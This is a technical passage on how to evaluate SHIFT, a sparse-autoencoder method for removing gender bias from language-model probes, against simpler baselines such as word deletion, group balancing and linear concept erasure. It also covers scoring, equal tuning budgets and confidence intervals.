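Korznikov and colleagues compared a fully trained sparse autoencoder (SAE) with three partly random versions. One had its directions fixed at random values, one had the weights that determine when each latent is active fixed at random values, and one had directions that could move only a little from a random start. They scored each version on a test of precise editing. For example, changing the model's answer about which country Paris is in should not change its answer about which language is spoken there. The score averages success at making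 the intended change and at leaving other facts untouched. On Gemma-2-2B, only the version with slightly movable directions matched the fully trained SAE (0.73 against 0.72).

That comparison is less damaging to SAEs than it sounds. "Slightly movable" means that a direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, it can still have a component of 0.6 along a useful direction learned in training. This freedom doesn't fully explain the result, because the score was still 0.68 when Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a component of about 0.31. But the versions with fully fixed parts did clearly worse, scoring 0.55 to 0.56 with fixed directions and 0.64 with fixed activation weights.

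An edit that changes nothing completely fails the first half of the score and passes the second, so it should score about 0.5. Relative to that baseline, the trained SAE gained 0.22, the one with fixed activation weights 0.14, and the one with fixed directions about 0.06. Learning the directions seems to account for most of the benefit, although a good editing score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how people evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves.

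They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features whose frequencies varied widely. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, while reproducing 71% of the variance. For SHIFT, this suggests that an SAE is more likely to have a latent for "she" than for a rare and subtle clue to gender.

One can also randomise the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on versions of Pythia with randomised weights. They had another language model describe each latent, then tested whether the description could be used to identify the text that activates it. In the larger models, latents from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. Somewhat reassuringly, the gap was wider for Pythia-70M,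 the model used in the main SHIFT experiment.

The latents from random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while those from trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A random network still gives each word its own pattern of activations, so an SAE can find a clear latent for "she" in a model that has learned nothing. Many of SHIFT's latents detect pronouns and names, so running it on a randomised Pythia would be a demanding control. If SHIFT removed the bias equally well there, the result would not depend on what the language model had learned.

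The choice of decomposition affects results on tasks like SHIFT's, but a decomposition that scores better on other tests can do worse on these. *ReSAE* (2026) tested a new type of SAE, designed for interventions at several layers at once, on Pythia-1.4B. With few active latents, it beat ordinary SAEs when a probe had to identify a concept from five latents (87.9% against 84.9%). It was also better at targeted ablation, where removing the latents for one category should hurt only that category's probe. On an automated version of SHIFT, however, the ordinary SAEs usually did better, apparently because ablating the new SAE's latents together also removed useful information.

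### What else did the ablation change?

A method can remove something valuable along with the unwanted signal. On Gemma, SHIFT's ablation without retraining lowered accuracy on male professors and female nurses from 99.6% to 77.5%, a much larger loss than the 7 points on Pythia. Retraining the probe brought accuracy back to 97.4%, so most of the information about professions had survived in a form that the old probe couldn't use.

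Removing an attribute may unavoidably remove some useful information too. Simai and colleagues prove their guarantees for the case where the attribute is independent of everything worth keeping, and they note that perfect erasure and perfect preservation are incompatible when the two are entangled. In real biographies, gender and profession are correlated, so some of what identifies a nurse also hints at gender. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) shows the trade-off on Bias in Bios. At the mildest setting, classification accuracy was 64.1% for gender and 70.2% for profession. At the strongest, it was 54.0% for gender and 54.2% for profession. Reporting only the gender scores would make the strongest setting look best.

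SHIFT's classifier has only one job, so damage to the language model's other abilities doesn't matter there. It would matter in a general-purpose model, which should stop assuming that a nurse is a woman but still recognise that "Alison" is usually a woman's name. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether ablation can achieve both in Gemma-2-9B. They asked the model to assign a gender or race to names, where there is a right answer, and to professions, where any consistent preference is a stereotype. They then ablated up to 100 latents per layer and measured both tasks again. Their measure of stereotyping compares the share P(c) of answers in each category with an even split R(c):

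KL = Σ P(c) · log(P(c) / R(c))

The best ablation for gender reduced stereotyping by 6.1% and raised accuracy on names by 0.8%. For race, the best ablation reduced stereotyping by 34.2% but lowered accuracy on names by 2.1%. Shan and Mueller conclude that the model uses different mechanisms to stereotype demographic groups and to recognise them.

The race result supports this better than the gender result. Suppose the model labels a profession female 90% of the time. The formula then gives 0.368, and reducing that by 6.1% lowers the share only to about 89%. Most professions hardly changed, so accuracy on names may have held up only because the ablation did so little. It is also odd that this accuracy didn't fall, because Shan and Mueller chose these latents for their influence on the names task. When they inspected the most influential latents, they found that these responded to formal and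 technical language, not to explicit mentions of demographic groups.

The same approach increased bias on education, which a test on gender alone would have missed. The model had to say what level of education each profession requires, and its answers were compared with US labour statistics instead of an even split. Ablating the latents with the most influence on the answers increased the bias by 75.5%, because the model defaulted to "Bachelor's degree" for too many professions. Ablating latents chosen by their correlation with the categories reduced it by 30.7%.

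A method that does well on this check may do poorly on the first. If a model can still tell that Alison is probably a woman, a new probe can presumably recover gender from its activations. The experimenter therefore has to decide beforehand whether the goal is to erase gender information from the model or only to stop the model from using it in one task.

### Why a disabled version is not a rival

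Most of these controls switch off or replace one part of the method. Random latents remove the selection, neurons remove the SAE, and frozen SAEs remove the learning. If the full method does better, the missing part contributed something. On Pythia without retraining, SHIFT beats random latents by 26.7 points and the neuron skyline by 13.0, but neither margin shows whether it beats deleting "she" and "he".

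The neuron skyline is a weak competitor to SHIFT because it makes poor use of the balanced set. Marks and colleagues correctly write in their conclusion that SHIFT is much more effective than a neuron-based method with an unfair advantage. But anyone who had balanced data with profession labels would train a classifier on it directly, as the oracle does, and get 93.0%, rather than use it to choose neurons to ablate and get 75.5%.

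A reduced version is a real alternative to the full method if it performs as well and needs fewer resources. For example, a single TopK SAE replaced sixteen SAEs and scored slightly higher. But it still requires training an SAE and finding the right latents in it, so its success is a reason to simplify SHIFT and doesn't show whether SHIFT is worth using instead of word deletion.

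## Choosing the cheap alternatives and giving them a fair chance

A real alternative to SHIFT is a method that someone with the same task and resources could have used instead. To find these alternatives, we first have to list the resources, which are given below for the professor-and-nurse task.

| Input | SHIFT | Word deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the unwanted signal | Not needed | Needed |
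| Group labels (here, each person's gender) | Not needed | Not needed |
| Balanced data for training | None | None |
| Balanced data for tuning | None on Pythia-70M; helped to choose the layer on Gemma-2-2B | Unknown |
| The model's activations | Many layers, with gradients | One layer |
| Pretrained SAEs | Needed | Not needed |
| Human judgement | Reading dozens of latents | Writing a short word list |
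| Compute | Moderate, or large if nobody has trained the SAEs yet | Very small |

A fair baseline gets the same inputs as the new method, or fewer. If a baseline with fewer inputs matches the new method, the extra inputs didn't help on that task. If it loses, the new method may have won because of the extra inputs rather than how it uses them. For example, beating word deletion with a method that uses 500 labelled examples of male nurses may only show that such examples are useful. A method that loses to a skyline, which gets more inputs, can still be the best choice for someone who lacks the extra ones.

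Here neither list contains the other, so one solution is to run the comparison twice. The first time, the people applying each method know about the bias, as they did on Bias in Bios. The second time they don't, so anyone deleting words must first find out which words matter, and there are simple methods for that too.

A fair comparison also includes human time, which is easy to overlook. At two minutes each, interpreting the 67 latents that SHIFT found on Pythia would take more than two hours. In that time, someone could write a far longer list of gendered words or label about 400 biographies at twenty seconds each.

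### The candidates

The last column below is about training data like the biased set, where the unwanted signal predicts the label perfectly.

| Baseline | How it works | What it needs | With a perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Trains on the data as they are | Nothing extra | Possible, but keeps the bias |
| Word deletion | Removes the words that carry the signal | A word list | Possible |
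| Word swapping | Adds a copy of each text with "he" and "she" (and similar words) exchanged | A list of word pairs | Possible |
| Instruction in the prompt | Tells the model to ignore the signal | Knowledge of the bias and a model that follows instructions | Possible |
| Subsampling groups | Discards examples until all groups are the same size | Group labels and examples of every group | Impossible |
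| Reweighting groups | Draws examples from small groups more often | Group labels and examples of every group | Impossible |
| Retraining the last layer | Keeps the network and refits its final linear layer on balanced data | A small balanced set with labels | Impossible without outside data |
| Removing the mean difference | Subtracts the direction that separates the two groups' average activations | Activations and labels for the signal | Destroys the label too, unless fitted on outside or edited data |
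| Linear concept erasure (LEACE) | Removes everything a linear probe could learn about the signal, with the smallest possible change | Activations and labels for the signal | Destroys the label too, unless fitted on outside or edited data |

An instruction in the prompt suits a model that answers in words, such as one that screens job applicants. It is unlikely to help with a probe on Pythia-70M, which was not trained to follow instructions. Asking a much larger model to name the profession in each biography might be the sensible choice in practice, but the comparison should list that model as an additional input.

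The standard version of last-layer retraining is deep feature reweighting. *Mind the GAP* (Rudner, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as training the network in the ordinary way, without group labels, and then refitting only the last layer on a balanced set. On Bias in Bios, the classifier is just a linear layer on top of a fixed language model, so this baseline is almost the same as the oracle. It becomes more informative if one varies the size of the balanced set. If fifty balanced biographies were enough to reach SHIFT's 93.1%, SHIFT would save its user the work of finding those fifty, and how much that matters would depend on the task.

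### Plain balancing against specialised methods

By 2021, researchers had proposed many specialised methods for raising worst-group accuracy. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared two of the best known with plain balancing. The first, gDRO, from Sagawa and colleagues, keeps shifting weight during training towards the groups with the highest loss. The second, Just Train Twice (JTT), needs no group labels for training. It trains a network briefly, then gives extra weight in a second round to the examples the network got wrong, on the assumption that most of them are minority examples.

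The comparison used four datasets, each with a different task: recognising blond hair in celebrity photographs, with gender as the unwanted signal; telling water birds from land birds; judging whether one sentence contradicts another, with negation words as the unwanted signal; and detecting toxic comments, with mentions of groups such as Muslims or women as the unwanted signal. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Balancing by class equalises only the number of examples with each label, such as toxic and non-toxic, so it needs no group labels.

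| Method | Group labels in training | Hair | Birds | Sentences | Comments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | No | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| JTT | No | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Reweighting classes | No | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Subsampling classes | No | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Reweighting groups | Yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
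| Subsampling groups | Yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| gDRO | Yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Reweighting classes did slightly better than JTT on average, and subsampling groups came within 1.7 points of gDRO while taking 5 minutes per pass through the data instead of 39. gDRO's lead comes entirely from the sentence-pair dataset. On the other three datasets, subsampling groups averaged 82.2% and gDRO 81.3%. But subsampling classes, also a simple method, did worse than doing nothing.

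Youbi Idrissi and colleagues think the sentence pairs are an exception because the correlation there is mild. Only about 7% of the pairs contain one of the negation words, and balancing the groups would keep just 9,126 of 206,175 pairs, which discards a lot of data to fix a small problem. This can't be the whole explanation, because balancing also keeps only 224 of the 4,795 bird photographs and did best of all on those. Perhaps a network already trained on millions of images needs very few examples to recognise a bird, but needs more of them to judge contradictions.

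The experiment also showed that group labels matter more for choosing a method's settings than for training it. The best method that trained without them averaged 76.2%, only 4.3 points below the best method that trained with them. But for every method in the table, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set, which requires group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, the scores fell by between 10.4 points (subsampling groups) and 24.4 points (subsampling classes). JTT, which people use because it trains without group labels, lost 19.7 points.

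Later work partly confirms these results. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) list scores for plain resampling that are within 1.6 points of gDRO's on all four of their image datasets. Their own method, which also uses group labels, beats resampling by 1.1 to 13.5 points, with the largest lead on the bird photographs (91.2% against 77.7%). However, they copied the older methods' scores on this dataset from an earlier benchmark, in which training with no intervention reached only 69.1%. With the same type of network, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5% with no intervention and 89.1% from subsampling groups. The new method's lead over that subsampling score is 2.1 points. Comparisons between papers are rough, but a 16-point difference between the two scores for training with no intervention suggests that training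 and tuning can matter more than the choice of method.

### Removing a direction from the activations

The simplest edit to the activations needs only the average activation over biographies of women, μ₁, and over biographies of men, μ₀. It subtracts from every activation the component along *w* = μ₁ − μ₀, which makes the two averages equal.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) proposed removing the mean difference as a replacement for a slower method from *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020). The slower method trains a linear classifier to detect gender, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats, because a new classifier can often still detect gender along another direction. In word embeddings, it took 10 to 15 rounds, while removing the mean difference took one. On biographies, the two did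 about equally well. With activations from BERT, an older language model, accuracy on professions was 75.2% for the mean difference and 74.7% for the slower method. The gap between the shares of men and women whose profession was correctly recognised, averaged over professions, was 0.083 for the mean difference and 0.065 for the slower method. The main weakness of the mean difference is that a few extreme points can pull an average away from where most of the data lie.

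Equal averages are the right target because, as *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved, no linear classifier can predict an attribute better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the attribute. The proof that equal averages are sufficient is short. A linear classifier's score for an average activation equals the average of its scores, so with the usual convex loss functions, a group's average loss is at least the loss at the group's average activation. If men and women share the same average, no linear classifier can therefore get a lower loss than one that gives everybody the same score.

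Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − x̄)

Here x̄ is the overall average, W rescales the activations so they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part related to the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

Even for linear classifiers, the guarantee covers only their loss. Suppose an activation is −1, −1 and 2 for three men and 1, 1 and −2 for three women. Both groups average zero, but the rule "positive means woman" classifies four of the six people correctly. An ordinary probe wouldn't learn that rule, because its loss is lowest with a weight of zero. The guarantee is also exact only on the data used to fit the edit.

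On Bias in Bios with BERT, LEACE lowered profession accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and the gap between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier to the edited activations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap went back up to 0.158. But retraining made SHIFT both more accurate and less biased. A comparison should therefore report both methods with and without retraining.

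LEACE and the mean difference don't need to count as separate baselines if the attribute has two values and the probe is a linear classifier retrained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). For such an attribute, both methods remove the same direction. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves that any two edits that remove the same direction lead to identical predictions after this kind of retraining. The predictions can differ if the probe is regularised or isn't retrained.

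### The cost of erasure when signal and label go together

Erasure does more damage as the link between the unwanted signal and the label gets stronger. He, Li and colleagues (2026) worked out why in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. In terms of the biography task, let β be the share of women who are nurses minus the share of men who are nurses, and let *d* be the difference between a classifier's average scores for nurses and professors of the same gender. If the classifier treats men and women in the same profession alike, women's average score is βd higher than men's because a larger share of them are nurses. Erasure removes this difference, so if *d* stays the same for both genders, the classifier must score women βd lower than men in the same profession.

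This mainly harms comparisons between people who fit the pattern. If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the chance that the classifier ranks a random female nurse as more nurse-like than a random male professor is

Φ((1 − β)Δ / √2)

where Δ is *d* divided by the spread and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose this chance would be 95% without the shift. It drops to 79% when β is 0.5, to 57% when β is 0.9, and to 50%, which is guessing, when β reaches 1. He and colleagues tested their predictions on 85 pairs of attributes in face photographs, and the predicted losses tracked the measured ones.

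Holstege and colleagues found the same trend in text. They made versions of Bias in Bios in which being a professor was increasingly correlated with being a man, and versions of a toxic-comment dataset in which toxicity was increasingly correlated with the comment's language. As the correlation grew, LEACE fell further behind their own method, which also removes the unwanted direction but preserves the covariance between the activations and the label. He and colleagues proved that this method cannot avoid the underlying conflict. If it keeps a linear signal about the profession, men's and women's average activations must still differ within at least one profession.

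In the biased set, β is exactly 1, so "woman" and "nurse" are the same label. An edit that removes gender therefore has to make the average representations of nurses and professors identical. By LEACE's guarantee, a linear probe trained on the edited representations cannot predict profession better than a constant guess.

Balancing fails for a simpler reason, which is that some groups have no examples. Subsampling would reduce every group to zero, and reweighting would have to give the missing groups an infinite weight. Methods that guess which examples belong to a minority cannot help either. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) improved on JTT's guesses by removing information about the class names from the image features, so that the first classifier has to rely on the background. On the bird photographs, 44.3% of the examples it flagged belonged to the worst-performing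 group, compared with 24.1% for JTT. But the method assumes that every group appears in the training data. The biased set has no male nurses to flag, so the examples a classifier gets wrong there are just unusual female nurses and male professors.

Word swapping offers a way round the lack of examples in which the two signals conflict. Exchanging "she" and "he" in a nurse's biography produces an artificial male nurse, and doing this to every biography gives a training set with all four groups in equal numbers. One can also use the pairs to find a direction for gender. Let xᵢ(she) and xᵢ(he) be the activations for the two versions of biography *i*, and take

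w = average over i of [xᵢ(she) − xᵢ(he)]

Both versions describe the same job, so the difference should contain much less information about profession than μ₁ − μ₀ does. This baseline needs a list of word pairs, but no gender labels, SAEs or biographies of real male nurses. Names and other clues to gender would remain, as they do with word deletion. Neither the SHIFT paper nor *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* includes this baseline. Because it edits the activations, as SHIFT does, it would be harder to dismiss as a vocabulary trick.

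Another option is to fit LEACE on biographies from the other twenty-six professions, for which the dataset includes gender labels. This uses more information than SHIFT had, so it would be a fair baseline only against a version of SHIFT that could use the same labels.

### Hidden help

A method can use information that isn't listed among its inputs, usually through tuning, as may have happened with the choice of layer for word deletion. Attempts to automate SHIFT also change its inputs. Karvonen and colleagues replaced the human with a procedure that selects latents using information about the unwanted signal, followed by an optional check by a language model. Scores with and without the check correlated at 0.81, so the selection step largely determined the scores. This is a reasonable way to compare SAEs, because they all get the same information. It can't show that SHIFT beats word deletion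 without knowledge of the bias, because the automated version has that knowledge.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), which tests SAEs trained for a particular subject area, goes further. Its version of SHIFT ablates between 1 and 200 latents, chosen by how much they contribute to detecting gender on the balanced set. The neuron baseline in the same experiment also uses the balanced set, so that comparison is fair in this respect. The original form of concept bottleneck probing uses only the biased set and a list of keywords, so SHIFT could beat it because of the balanced data alone.

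Some methods train on validation data. Rudner and colleagues do this with the group-labelled validation sets of standard benchmarks, and note that earlier work did the same to imitate a situation in which only a few examples have group labels. This is acceptable, but a baseline that uses the same data only to choose its settings benefits less from it. The baseline should be free to train on it too.

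Choosing a setting by its test score inflates the result even when all the settings are equally good. Suppose the measured scores vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 2 points, within the range Youbi Idrissi and colleagues saw between repeated runs. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of ten scores will be about 3.1 points too high on average, and the highest of fifty about 4.5. A method tried with fifty settings could therefore appear 4.5 points better than an equally good baseline tried with one.

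### Equal tuning

On the training side, the remedy is to give the debiasing method and the baselines the same amount of tuning. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tried fifty random combinations of settings for every method and ran each combination five times. The plain methods had as few as four settings to tune and JTT had six, so fifty trials covered JTT's possibilities less thoroughly. Fixing the number of trials takes into account the extra work of using a method that needs more tuning, though one could argue that JTT deserved more trials.

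Without such a budget, a baseline can look bad by accident. On the toxic comments, the five best combinations of settings for reweighting classes had worst-group accuracies from 52.6% to 68.3%. For reweighting groups, the range was only 71.4% to 72.0%. Someone who tried only a few combinations could easily have concluded that reweighting classes was worse than doing nothing, which scored 61.3%.

He and colleagues give a good example of keeping tuning and testing apart. In their experiments on faces, they used 20% of the people for all exploratory work and left the other 80% untouched until the main experiment. There, they used one part of the data to fit the erasure, another to train classifiers to recover the erased attribute, and a third to measure the results. They also decided in advance on their hypotheses and which results would count as support.

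When the correlation is perfect, tuning is harder. The experimenter can still choose each method's settings by accuracy on held-out biased biographies after the intervention, but this favours settings that preserve useful information and is a poor measure of how much gender information remains. The experimenter could instead tune both methods on a different pair of professions that has balanced data, then use the same settings here. If neither approach seems adequate, the experimenter can report results at every layer for both methods, so readers can see how much depends on the choice of layer.

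### A worked example: toxic comments

Suppose a website wants to flag toxic comments, but its classifier has learned to treat any mention of a religion, race, gender or sexual orientation as a sign of toxicity. Someone proposes to fix this with SHIFT, using a probe on a language model's activations, existing SAEs and two hours of a person's time.

The toxic-comment dataset from the balancing experiments contains 269,038 training comments. Of those that mention one of the listed groups, 16.4% are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the rest. All four combinations of group mention and toxicity are common, and the smallest has 12,731 comments. If the website has labels for these mentions, the obvious baselines are subsampling, which would keep 50,924 comments, and reweighting. Both reached a worst-group accuracy of about 72%, compared with 61.3% without intervention. Those figures come from retraining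 all of BERT, so a fair comparison would require rerunning both with a probe on the same activations that SHIFT uses.

Erasure is also a strong baseline here. The difference in toxicity rates gives a β of only 0.085, which by the formula above would lower a 95% chance of ranking a pair correctly to about 93%. Removing the mean difference takes a few lines of code and needs the same labels as balancing.

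If the website has no such labels, it can search for the words instead and use the two hours to list them. Deletion is riskier here than it was for biographies, where the pronouns were irrelevant to the job, because a comment that attacks Muslims may look harmless without the word "Muslims". Replacing each word with a neutral one, such as "people", would preserve the grammar and perhaps some of the hostility. Swapping one group for another is less useful, because the result still mentions a group. If a current language model can read the comments, another baseline is to instruct it to ignore which group a comment mentions.

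To copy the conditions of the professor-and-nurse task, the experimenter could keep only the 17,784 toxic comments that mention a group and an equal number of non-toxic comments that mention none. Every toxic comment would then contain a mention and no non-toxic comment would, so balancing would be impossible, and LEACE fitted to these comments would erase toxicity along with the mentions. Word replacement and the instruction would still work. A direction computed by pairing each toxic comment with a copy that uses neutral words might also work, but it would come only from toxic comments. Making pairs from non-toxic comments would require inserting mentions, which is harder to automate than changing "she" to "he".

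The experimenter would give SHIFT and each baseline the same number of trials, and choose the layer and the probe's penalty on held-out comments from the biased set. Before opening the test set, the experimenter should also decide which baseline SHIFT has to beat, or report all of them. Picking the strongest of six baselines by test score would give the baselines the same unfair advantage that SHIFT would get if its layer were picked that way.

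## Scoring the comparison

A rise from 62% to 88% is more impressive if the best achievable accuracy is 89% than if it is 99%. Karvonen and colleagues therefore score a method by the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

S = (A_method − A_biased) / (A_oracle − A_biased)

A_method is the accuracy after the intervention, which for SHIFT is the ablation. A_biased is the accuracy of the ordinary biased probe, and A_oracle is the accuracy of the oracle. A method that doesn't change accuracy scores 0, one that matches the oracle scores 1, and one that lowers accuracy gets a negative score.

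On Pythia-70M, the biased probe scored 61.9% and the oracle 93.0%, a gap of 31.1 points. SHIFT without retraining reached 88.5%, so its score is

S = (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 26.6 / 31.1 = 0.86.

The table applies the same formula to the other accuracies that Marks and colleagues report, and to word deletion at layer 4.

| Method | Pythia-70M: average | Pythia-70M: worst group | Gemma-2-2B: average | Gemma-2-2B: worst group |
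|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck probing | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Word deletion, layer 4 | about 0.79 | not reported | not tested | not tested |
| SHIFT | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The score for word deletion is approximate because *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* reports 63% for the biased probe, which would make the score 0.78.

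Word deletion at layer 1 reached 93.7%, but we can't score that result without reference accuracies for the same layer. It would score 0.99 if the biased probe and the oracle reached 65% and 94% at layer 1, but only 0.86 if they reached 80% and 96%. Using the layer 4 references gives 1.02, but that score means very little because it mixes two layers. Training two more probes at layer 1, one on the unedited biased set and one on balanced data, would supply the missing references.

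A score above 1 is not necessarily a mistake, because the oracle has random error too. In the embedding experiment, word deletion beat the oracle, so its score is above 1 for any biased probe below the oracle's 89%.

Errors in the references also affect the score. If the gap is G points, a one-point error in the method's accuracy changes S by 1/G, which is 0.03 for a gap of 31.1 points but 0.20 for a gap of 5. A one-point error in the oracle's accuracy changes S by about S/G, and one in the biased probe's accuracy changes it by about (1 − S)/G. When a method nearly matches the oracle, S is close to 1, so an error in the oracle's accuracy changes the score about as much as an equal error in the method's.

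All three accuracies must come from the same balanced test set. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) breaks this rule in the example it uses to explain the score. Its A_biased is 95% accuracy on biased data and its A_oracle is 75% accuracy on unbiased data, so A_oracle − A_biased is −20 points. With these values, a classifier that was always right after the ablation would score −0.25, and one that fell to 75% would score a perfect 1.

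### Spurious Correlation Removal

The automated version of SHIFT from Karvonen and colleagues uses this score to rate SAEs. It is called Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) and is now part of *SAEBench*. The benchmark trains one linear probe on a biased set and a second to detect the unwanted signal. It then ranks the SAE's latents by

importance = (v · p)(a₁ − a₀)

where v is the latent's direction, p is the second probe's weights, and a₁ and a₀ are the latent's average coefficients on biographies of women and of men. The first factor measures how strongly the latent pushes the probe towards "woman", and the second how much more active it is for women. A latent for commas may be active all the time, but it ranks low because it is about equally active for both.

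The benchmark sets the top N latents to zero, measures the first probe's accuracy on balanced data without retraining it, and computes S. *SAEBench* tests values of N from 5 to 500 and mainly reports results for 20. It averages over eight pairs of classes, four from Bias in Bios and four from Amazon product reviews. In the reviews, the label is the product category and the unwanted signal is whether the review is positive. After 22 minutes of setup, scoring an SAE takes about six minutes.

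This is a convenient way to find out which SAE best separates one concept from another, and *SAEBench* covers more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. But it doesn't test whether SHIFT beats a simple baseline that would replace the whole method, such as deleting words. The main alternative in its charts is principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions along which activations vary most, which could replace only the SAE within SHIFT. If one SAE scores 0.4 and another 0.3, the first is better for this purpose, but both could be far worse than a script that deletes pronouns. *SAEBench* acknowledges that baselines outperform SAEs on several of its tasks, and it keeps those tasks for coverage.

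Researchers were still using SCR to compare SAEs in 2026. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) used it in *Aligned Training* to test a new SAE training method. Their SAEs scored higher than ordinary ones at every sparsity level on Pythia-160M. On Gemma-2-2B, they scored slightly lower when few latents were active and higher when more were. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) also reports SCR scores for a set of SAEs on Gemma-2-2B.

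SCR may be unreliable even for ranking SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. From the spread, he calculated that if two SAEs are scored once each, their scores must differ by at least 0.031 at N = 10, or 0.086 at N = 500, for the difference to be meaningful. He also trained four variants of one SAE design with three seeds each. At N = 5, 10 and 50, a different variant scored best with each training seed.

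Chanin then used artificial data from *SynthSAEBench*, in which the true features are known. At N = 10, an SAE built directly from the true features scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. At N = 500, SAEs whose directions matched the true features more closely tended to get lower SCR scores (correlation −0.64). One possible reason is that a good SAE stores the unwanted signal in a few latents, so zeroing 500 also removes hundreds of useful ones. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR.

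He objects to SCR as a measure of SAE quality. Someone who only wants a less biased classifier cares about its accuracy on balanced data, which the share-of-gap score still measures regardless of how good the SAE is.

### How the starting bias affects the score

For people who break the pattern, a probe's answer can match either their profession label or their gender label, but not both. Its accuracies on profession and gender therefore add up to at most 150% on balanced data. A probe that scores 95% on profession can score at most 55% on gender, so removing gender from it can hardly improve it.

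Karvonen and colleagues removed profession instead of gender on Gemma-2-2B because their probes for that model relied mostly on profession. With a large batch size (the number of examples the probe processes before each weight update), accuracy on gender was below 55%. Smaller batches produced a more even mix of the two signals, and a high learning rate made the strength and direction of the bias vary. With the final settings, the professor-and-nurse probe still favoured profession. The probe that Marks and colleagues trained on the same model and professions favoured gender, with accuracy of 67.7% on profession and 81.9% on gender.

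A good SCR score on Gemma may therefore reflect how well an SAE removes information about professions. The equivalent word-deletion baseline would have to delete words about nursing and academia, which are much harder to list than pronouns.

The score also depends on the choice of classes. On Pythia-70M, the best SAE raised accuracy on profession from 72% to 91% for professors and nurses, and from 63% to 88% for architects and journalists. Karvonen and colleagues average over several pairs to reduce this dependence, and they chose pairs for which the biased probe scored at least 60% on both labels. This avoids very small gaps, but it limits the average to pairs where there was bias to remove.

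The starting accuracy can vary even for a single pair. For professors and nurses on Pythia-70M, Karvonen and colleagues report that a biased probe scored 72% in one experiment and 59% in another. If the oracle's accuracy were 93%, a method that reached 90% would score 0.86 with the first starting accuracy and 0.91 with the second. Papers should therefore report the accuracies of the biased probe, the method and the oracle along with the score.

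### How much a small difference means

Neither Marks and colleagues nor the post on word deletion gives error bars. As an invented example of how large the uncertainty might be, suppose word deletion classifies 1,874 of 2,000 test biographies correctly (93.7%) and SHIFT with retraining classifies 1,862 correctly (93.1%), a difference of 12 biographies.

Because both classifiers see the same biographies, the ones that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. Suppose they disagree on 116, with only word deletion right on b = 64 of them and only SHIFT right on c = 52. With n test biographies, the difference and its standard error are

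D = (b − c) / n = 12 / 2,000 = 0.6 points

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(116 − 0.07) / 2,000 = 0.54 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the difference is 0.6 points, plus or minus about 1.1. The true difference could plausibly be from 0.5 points in SHIFT's favour to 1.7 in favour of word deletion. Treating the two results as if they came from separate sets of biographies would give a wider margin of 1.5 points, so researchers should record each classifier's answer to each text. If the classifiers disagreed at the same rate, reducing the margin to 0.6 points would take about 6,200 biographies.

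Worst-group accuracy is less certain because it comes from fewer texts. If the worst group has 500 biographies and the classifier gets a share p = 0.89 of them right, the margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 500) = 1.96 × √(0.89 × 0.11 / 500) = 2.7 points.

The published worst-group accuracies of 89.2% for word deletion and 89.0% for SHIFT with retraining would be indistinguishable in a test of this size. Taking the lowest of several noisy results also makes worst-group accuracy look too low. If a classifier's true accuracy were 93% on each of four groups of 500, the lowest measured accuracy would average about 91.8%.

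These intervals cover only the choice of test texts. Another training run might give a different result, because the random seed and the sample of training biographies would change. If each method is trained k times, and the results vary between runs with standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the standard error of the difference between the averages is roughly

SE_total = √(SE² + (s₁² + s₂²) / k).

Suppose the difference in the example is an average over five runs of each method, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points for both. The margin then grows from 1.1 to about 2.1 points, or slightly more with a correction for the small number of runs.

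SHIFT's results can also vary because different people may judge the same latents differently, as Marks and colleagues note. Several people should judge the latents independently, and several should write word lists for the baseline.

### Showing that a baseline is good enough

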